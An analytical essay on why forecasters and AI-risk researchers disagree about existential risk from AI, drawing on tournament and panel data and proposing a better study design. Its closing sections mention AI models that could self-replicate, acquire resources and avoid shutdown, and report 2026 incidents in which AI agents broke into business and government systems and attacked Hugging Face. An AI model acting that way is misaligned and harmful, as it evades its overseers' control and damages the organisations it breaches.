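Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically sifting the evidence, but less puzzling if people search for confirming evidence when there is little risk that events will soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts of long-run AI risk would be.

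Both patterns can arise without a biased search. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. A person whose friends mostly share her worry may expect strangers to share it too, so the second pattern suggests that the camps had been listening to different people. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

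Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. If the gap came only from what people had read about AI, their views on nuclear war should not follow the same pattern. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain the pattern, but so would a social circle that discusses all these risks together.

The participants probably shared less information than four months would have allowed. In an account that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions and had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He had also spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people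 thought recent AI progress was hype, and he had no case ready for them.

Another participant, commenting below the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, that most people seemed to write their notes hastily, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Alexander objected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He suspected this might be true of some of the AI experts too, for example if they built robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

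Alexander's own reaction shows how far conclusions alone can move someone. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, and the tournament's medians brought him down to between 20% and 25%. He said his strongest reason for not going lower was McCluskey's description of the skeptics' arguments, which he thought were bad. Clara similarly discounted her colleague after he contradicted her several times, but she knew only his verdicts, while Alexander knew some of the skeptics' reasoning.

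### The 2023 collaboration

The institute designed its second project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, partly to test objections like Alexander's. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

This time there were only 22 people and one main subject. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organizers expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

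The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The organizers asked everyone to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The skeptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that argues AI could transform the world this century, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

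Both groups debated on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarized the other's views. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question, and came up with about 250 ideas for them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

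| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the fall came from the concerned side. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell slightly, so by that measure they moved away from the concerned group.

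Even this small convergence came partly from events outside the project. GPT-4 had appeared just before it began, and governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave this greater concern as their reason. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a kind of AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Only one cited what looks like new evidence about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

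The skeptics thought AI was more likely to kill many people than to end civilization permanently, but this explains only part of the gap between the camps. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, while the median skeptic put it at 1%.

### Whether each side understood the other

In a final survey, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers, so readers can compare a group's own arguments with the other group's account of them.

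| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100 | Skeptical | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptical | Yes |
| Theory should not count for much without real examples | Skeptical | Yes |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Skeptical | Yes |
| Little evidence shows that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Skeptical | Not as a separate point |
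| 2100 is too soon | Skeptical | Not as a separate point |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a transformative technology | Concerned | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same dangerous subgoals | Concerned | Yes |
| Alignment is hard and nobody has solved it | Concerned | Yes |
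| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude, on what they call moderate evidence, that lack of engagement or understanding is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Their finding answers much of Alexander's objection, because these skeptics could repeat most of the arguments and had discussed them with people who believed them, yet still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

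But the comparison is a lenient test. The organizers sorted the answers themselves, and they acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding than the ability to summarize, and that it takes longer to reach. Some participants said the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

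The one argument the skeptics left out altogether may be the most important. Each side thinks the future the other expects would require many separate things to happen. As a reader noted below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the concerned group listed the skeptics' version of this argument, but the skeptics did not list the concerned group's. A person's view of which future will happen by default, and which needs a special explanation, is close to being their prior. Someone who doesn't realize that the other side starts from a different default may follow every later step of the argument and still find the conclusion absurd.

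### How far the gap should have closed

Evidence multiplies odds, so we can use odds to compare the result with what selective exposure would predict. Before the project, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the skeptics'.

If selection had opened the whole gap, the two groups would have started with the same prior. If the evidence each had picked up was equally strong, that prior was about 1.8%, and each group's reading had shifted its odds 18-fold in its own direction (18 times 18 is roughly 333). Both would return to 1.8% after sharing all their evidence. If selection had opened only half of the gap, a factor of 18 out of the 333, full sharing would leave the medians at 7.2% and 0.43%.

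| | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 25% | 0.10% |
| Predicted, if selection opened the whole gap | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Predicted, if selection opened half of it | 7.2% | 0.43% |
| Observed | 20% | 0.12% |

The observed figures are far from both predictions. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell from 333 to 208, which closes about 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

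The predictions assume that each side received all of the other's evidence, which it plainly did not. If only a fraction got through, and both sides read it the same way, then

share of the gap closed = share that selection opened × share of the evidence that got through

The project gives only the left side, about 8%. The table shows what that implies for selection.

| Share of the evidence that got through | Share of the gap that selection opened |
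|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Half | 16% |
| A quarter | 32% |
| A tenth | 81% |

With only eleven people in each group, the 8% is imprecise. It is probably also too high as a measure of the discussion's effect, because some of the movement came from the news.

If the eight weeks conveyed most of the relevant evidence, selection explains little of the gap. Selection could still explain most of it if they conveyed only a tenth of the evidence, but there is some reason to doubt this explanation. If selection had opened the whole gap, one of the camps must have moved 18-fold away from the truth. As the calculation for B's camp showed, evidence that misleading can reach at most one reader in 18, unless the members of the camp all rely on the same few sources. But then those sources would hold most of the evidence, and eight weeks should have been enough to share them. The remaining possibility is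 that the organizers happened to recruit the few people who had been misled, which is more likely if they searched for people with extreme views.

### Objections to the test

#### Weeks against years

Someone who has worked on AI safety for three years may have spent 5,000 hours on it, so the skeptics' 80 hours would be under 2% of that. But hours are a poor measure of evidence, because the first few days of reading on a subject usually teach more than a later month. The skeptics also had Karnofsky's essays and a list of recommended reading, already chosen for their importance. If a skeptic had missed a decisive argument, she should have met it in 80 hours. She could not have acquired the researcher's familiarity with hundreds of small results and with how AI systems behave in practice, which may be what convinced the researcher.

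A much shorter exposure has changed the views of people who were new to the subject. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads an institute that argues advanced AI will probably kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody impedes the companies developing it.

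| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

One would expect this pattern if people respond to arguments that are new to them. That would also help explain the tournament participants' stubbornness, since most of them had presumably heard the main arguments already. But if they already knew the other side's case, selective exposure would not explain why they disagreed.

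The talk is weak evidence about the camps in any case. People who came to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were already worried, with an average estimate of 50.5% before the talk. One of the researchers gave the talk, the second survey immediately followed it, and there was no comparison group. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the subject gave no higher estimates than newcomers, which does not suggest that reading had made them more concerned.

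#### Recruiting people who were known to disagree

For the 2023 project, the organizers chose the skeptics from people who still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. This excluded anyone persuaded by the arguments in 2022, so the project tested people who had already seen the same arguments as the other camp without being won over. The concerned participants were included partly because they could present their view well, and people who can do that have usually answered the objections many times. Both choices suited the organizers' aim of finding out what drives the disagreement, but they make the project a poor guide to how much an ordinary skeptical researcher's view would change.

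Recruiting people for their extreme opinions can also produce convergence unrelated to discussion. If people's estimates vary from day to day, those who gave the highest ones will tend to give lower ones next time. This could explain part of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%.

#### Unequal hours, and reading in one direction

The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group. If their low estimates came from not knowing the case for concern, they should have changed their estimates the most, but they hardly changed them. This is the project's best single piece of evidence against Alexander's explanation and against the idea, which Field also suggests, that skepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity.

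There is much less evidence about the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a reading list for the skeptics but none for the concerned group, who learned the skeptics' case from the forum and the calls. One skeptic complained that the concerned side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity." If selective reading had pushed the concerned group's estimates up, 31 hours of mostly conversation would have done little to correct that. The concerned group still moved further than the skeptics in percentage points, though half of those who moved gave the news as their reason.

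#### Summaries in place of evidence

Participants mostly exchanged arguments and forecasts. A forum post that says alignment is hard, with a few sentences of support, is close to coarse advice, because the reader has to decide whether to trust the writer. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups largely distrusted each other's analyses and disagreed about whose opinion deserved weight. (On the short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and experts of 2022 were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.) Much of the 80 hours went into finding and forecasting cruxes, which left less time to study what the other side relied on.

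Some of the disagreement would probably remain however much evidence the two sides shared, because both already knew the facts behind it. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals disappeared. Everyone in the project had heard of both patterns, but the two groups disagreed about which one AI resembles and how far to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned side relies on such arguments because it predicts a break with precedent and so has no past cases to cite.

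The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. This disagreement over what follows from powerful AI, and how fast, looks more like the podcast guests' differences over forecasts and causes than like ignorance of one another's facts. Differences in interpretation can sustain that kind of disagreement indefinitely.

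The two projects make it unlikely that the camps are far apart simply because each has not heard the other's main arguments. They provide much less evidence on whether people learned to weigh those arguments differently through years of different reading, the part of selective exposure that remains untested.

### A better test

#### Whom to recruit

A better test would start with people who haven't been sorted by opinion. The organizers could invite machine-learning researchers and forecasters at random, without mentioning AI risk in the invitation, as Gates did. They should include people whose estimates lie between 1% and 10%. The 2023 organizers looked only for people below 1% or above 10%, though at least two participants began between those figures. The organizers would also have to pay well, since busy experts were the ones who left the 2022 tournament.

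They should then assign people at random to one of three programs. One group would study both camps' evidence. People in the second would spend the same time on more work from the camp they already agreed with. The third would study something unrelated, to measure how much the news had changed people's views in the meantime. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, each program needs about 64 people, or 192 in all. The 2022 tournament had 169, so recruiting that many is feasible. With eleven people in a group, only an effect of more than a full standard deviation would probably be detected.

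#### What to share

Each camp would nominate the studies, data and incidents that had influenced it most, including results that had gone against it. People in the first program would study both sets in full and take quizzes on them, like the Fox viewers who watched CNN. This prevents the selective reading in Vaccari's model, where readers check unwelcome evidence closely and skim the rest. The organizers could remove the names of researchers and institutions for a random half of the participants. If that half changes its views more than the other half, distrust of the other camp had been keeping people from accepting the evidence.

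The camps could also produce some of the evidence together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects in which rivals had designed a study together. About 34% said that they or their rivals had changed their beliefs, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. Nobody who had abandoned such a project replied, so these figures probably make the method look better than it is. The scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters, because their projects ended with data that both sides had agreed in advance to accept.

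#### How long it should last

The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a future collaboration would do better with a smaller group of people who work well together, more time, in-person meetings and help from researchers. A smaller group would make the result harder to distinguish from chance, so it might be best to run the large experiment and follow a small part of it more intensively.

Everyone should work the same number of hours, and the organizers should record their estimates several times, for instance after 10, 40 and 80 hours. If the gap narrows early and then stops changing, more time would probably not help, and the objection about weeks against years would be much weaker. If the gap is still narrowing at 80 hours, the objection still applies. Another survey a year later would show whether the changes had lasted, which they did not for the Fox viewers.

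#### What to measure

When estimates are this low, the answer format matters. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Forecasters may be less sensitive to the format, but a shift from 0.10% to 0.12% means little next to a difference that large. Participants should therefore answer in both formats, before and after seeing the evidence.

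Participants should also say whether they already knew each item of evidence. This would directly measure the share of the other side's evidence that was new to each person, which the 2023 project left unknown. If selective exposure caused the split, people for whom most of the material was new should move furthest toward the other camp.

Finally, participants should estimate a likelihood ratio for each item. Suppose the concerned camp gives an experiment a ratio of 3 and the skeptical camp gives it a ratio of 1. Showing the experiment to both camps would then triple the ratio between their odds, and organizers who measured only the final estimates might conclude that people had refused to listen. If the camps know the same evidence and agree on the ratios but still disagree about the risk, the remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

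To check whether people understand the other side, each person could write the best case for it, and people on that side could try to tell that case apart from ones their own members wrote.

At 80 hours each, 192 people would work about 15,000 hours. The 2023 collaboration took roughly 1,200.

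## Which answers would move both camps, and what has been learned since

Argument barely changed the two camps' views, but events might, so the 2023 collaboration asked its participants about 37 possible events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance that it would happen, and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen, since the two estimates have to average out to the person's present one. They also measured how much learning whether the event happened would change one person's estimate, and how much it would narrow the gap between two people's.

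### How much an answer would move one person

They call the first measure "value of information." Information had value for the farmer if it improved her choice about the well. Here the only choice is which probability to publish, and their figures match the expected fall in entropy, the measure Matějka and McKay use.

In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes." A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

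1. The two estimates average out to her present one, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.
2. Her entropy is now 0.562. It would be 0.232 after a yes and 0.608 after a no, which averages 0.533.
3. She therefore expects the answer to remove 0.029 of her uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.562, so the answer is worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

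The median concerned participant's own best question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5% as much.

An alarming answer adds little to a question's value if the person thinks it very unlikely. If AI systems caused two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But she thinks the chance of this is only about 0.2%, so the question ranks low. Her low estimate also limits how far she can expect any question to move her, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever reach 1%.

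### How far an answer would narrow a gap

An answer that moves two people a long way need not bring them closer. Suppose that both give "yes" the same probability *c*. The person with the higher estimate goes from *x* to *x*₁ after a yes and *x*₀ after a no, and the other goes from *y* to *y*₁ or *y*₀. If the first person's estimate stays the higher one either way, the gap they should expect afterwards is

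*c*(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + (1 − *c*)(*x*₀ − *y*₀) = [*cx*₁ + (1 − *c*)*x*₀] − [*cy*₁ + (1 − *c*)*y*₀] = *x* − *y*

which is the gap they have now. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a skeptic at 1% who gives her best question a 20% chance of a yes. A yes takes her to 3.37% and a no to 0.41%. Suppose that she and the concerned participant at 25% have the same question in mind. A yes would shrink the gap between them from 24 points to 2.8, but a no, which is four times as likely, would widen it to 29.3. The average is 24.

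If one of the answers reversed the order of their views, the expected gap would grow. The result also holds for Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure of disagreement, because that measure is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence cannot fall on average when both people assign the same probability to each answer.

The expected gap between two people can therefore shrink only if they give the question's answer different probabilities. In another of the project's examples, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely.

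### The best shared question

The question that would do most to bring the camps together was whether METR, or a similar project, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best AI models can work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues compared each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants, making 121 pairs. This question, which they asked in two slightly different versions, narrowed the gap more than any other for 49 pairs, and the next best question did so for seven. They illustrate the question with the pair that had the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael.

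| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if METR makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

They average the last two rows using a single probability for the finding, 22.17%, which comes from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The expected gap is then 21.67 points, about 4.5% smaller than now, but the published figures are 21.48 points and 5.35%. The 5.35% matches their logarithmic measure, which they seem to have applied to the gap in points. Either way, the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average.

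The choice of weights matters more than this discrepancy. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.69 points, so she expects no narrowing. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.87 points, so he expects the gap to narrow by 1.8 points. He thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will then worry less. The 5% figure is a compromise between their forecasts that neither of them holds. The geometric mean also falls closer to the lower forecast when two people are far apart. The median forecasts for the finding were 1% among skeptics and 25% among the concerned, which combine to 5.5%, while a simple average would give 13%.

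Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing and the concerned camp becomes a little less worried. If METR did make the finding, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Among the concerned participants, one would add 10 points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while another would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. James, a skeptic, objected that models might only barely have these abilities, and that a finding would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

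### Why the camps would watch different things

The two camps' most informative questions hardly overlapped. The table gives median forecasts. The concerned group's starting estimate was 25% and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
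| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 is over 90% likely | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

By her own estimates, a skeptic who spends an hour a week on this subject would learn nothing about the risk from following work on solving alignment. A concerned researcher would likewise learn nothing from forecasts about lethal technology. If both want accurate probabilities, they do best to follow different evidence, so their choices meet the second condition for rational selective exposure even if neither prefers sources that agree with them.

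Each camp's top question was whether the people it already trusts will change their minds. A warning from superforecasters would impress a skeptic because superforecasters usually agree with her. Calvert makes the same argument for the like-minded adviser. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered gave no weight to the alignment researchers' opinion. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me," much as Clara discounted a colleague who kept contradicting her.

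The most likely outcome is that neither set of experts changes its mind. Someone with the concerned group's median figures would then go from 25% to about 30%, and someone with the skeptics' median figures would go from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Both would have moved further from the other camp by sensibly watching the question that matters most to them. Exchanging the answers would not undo this, because each camp would give the other's answer little or no weight. This fails the fourth condition, so it is a case of interpreting evidence differently.

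The same kind of difference appeared over economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no change. Some took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near, others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

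These forecasts are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, and each group had 11 people, so chance could reorder much of the ranking, though the concerned group's top questions were fairly stable. Several popular questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy grows by 4% a year and whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release.

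### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI, and progress was faster than both groups expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

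| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

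The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one alone.

On other topics, the experts went wrong by expecting fast change. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change.

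These records give neither group much reason to defer to the other, and people's accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. Faster progress by itself would not have changed the skeptics' estimates much either. In 2023, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if it didn't.

### What the expert panel shows

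In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

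The panel's experts and superforecasters now largely agree about how fast AI will advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. By then the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did.

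| Question (2026) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The question in the first row is when most of the panel will agree that such an AI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it handled an earlier question framed this way, and the institute corrected it.

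The best evidence that a gap has narrowed comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On a scale where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Shared evidence should have this effect when people interpret it the same way, and the evidence here was AI's progress, which would have been hard for anyone on the panel to miss.

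The last row of the table comes from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that experts and superforecasters also give similar forecasts for serious but limited harm, with the superforecasters again slightly higher. The two groups could still disagree about catastrophe, since the 2023 skeptics also thought that AI might kill many people without ending civilization.

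The institute's summary of the wave gives only the experts' forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Both figures are lower than the AI experts' median of 12% in 2022, but the institute recruited a different and broader set of experts this time, so the drop may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The fivefold difference between the scenarios suggests that the pace of progress by 2030 is a good crux for the experts. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

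The tenth wave, the latest found, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Superforecasters expect a smaller difference. They may agree with the experts about how fast AI will improve but expect the improvement to change the world less.

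### The incidents of 2026

In 2023, the skeptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and in 2026 both camps saw some. That year, AI agents from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems in the United States and Australia, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). These breaches are relevant to the METR question but are not the finding it requires, which is an evaluator's conclusion that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being switched off.

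Alarming news can widen a gap even when both sides interpret it the same way. If both camps gave the breaches a likelihood ratio of 3, the concerned group's 20% would become 43% and the skeptics' 0.12% would become 0.36%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 42, but the ratio between their odds would stay at 208. To keep the gap at 20 points while the concerned group stayed at 3, the skeptics would need a ratio of about 250. But the concerned group may give the breaches a ratio near 1 if it thought they were almost certain by now whether or not a catastrophe follows. A survey taken after the incidents should therefore report odds as well as percentages.

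The incidents also provided evidence about how people respond to AI risk. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who has studied how AI might contribute to a terrorist attack, told the Gazette that they had provoked "a reckoning among the public and policymakers." In September, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models. Three concerned participants in the 2023 project had lowered their estimates of the risk because people had begun to take it seriously, and many skeptics had always expected society to react in time. Some members of both camps may therefore have become less worried after the summer.

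Public statements help little, because they mostly come from people whose position was already known. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. On the other side, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024, was republished in October 2026 with a new introduction that calls today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. It argues that such numbers come from no validated model or method. If so, a change in the gap between two medians would be little evidence about the risk itself, though it would still show whether people had changed their minds.

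In a survey of AI researchers published in September 2026, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, before the incidents, so the rise was not a reaction to them. The survey also draws a new sample each time, so part of the rise could come from who replied.

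No one seems to have published a survey of the same people before and after the summer of 2026. The expert panel's tenth wave closed on 7 July, before the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that now produces weekly estimates, but these come from AI models, and the dashboard opened only on 11 September. Harford reports that the models' estimate of the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 is less than 5%. The institute gives 2% for the experts on the human panel.

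No one seems to have asked the 22 participants of the 2023 collaboration again either. The gap has narrowed on how fast AI will progress and how much it will matter by 2040, but it is unknown whether it has narrowed on existential catastrophe. The panel's members gave their forecasts of catastrophe a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so the institute could find out how the summer's events affected those forecasts by asking them the same question again.
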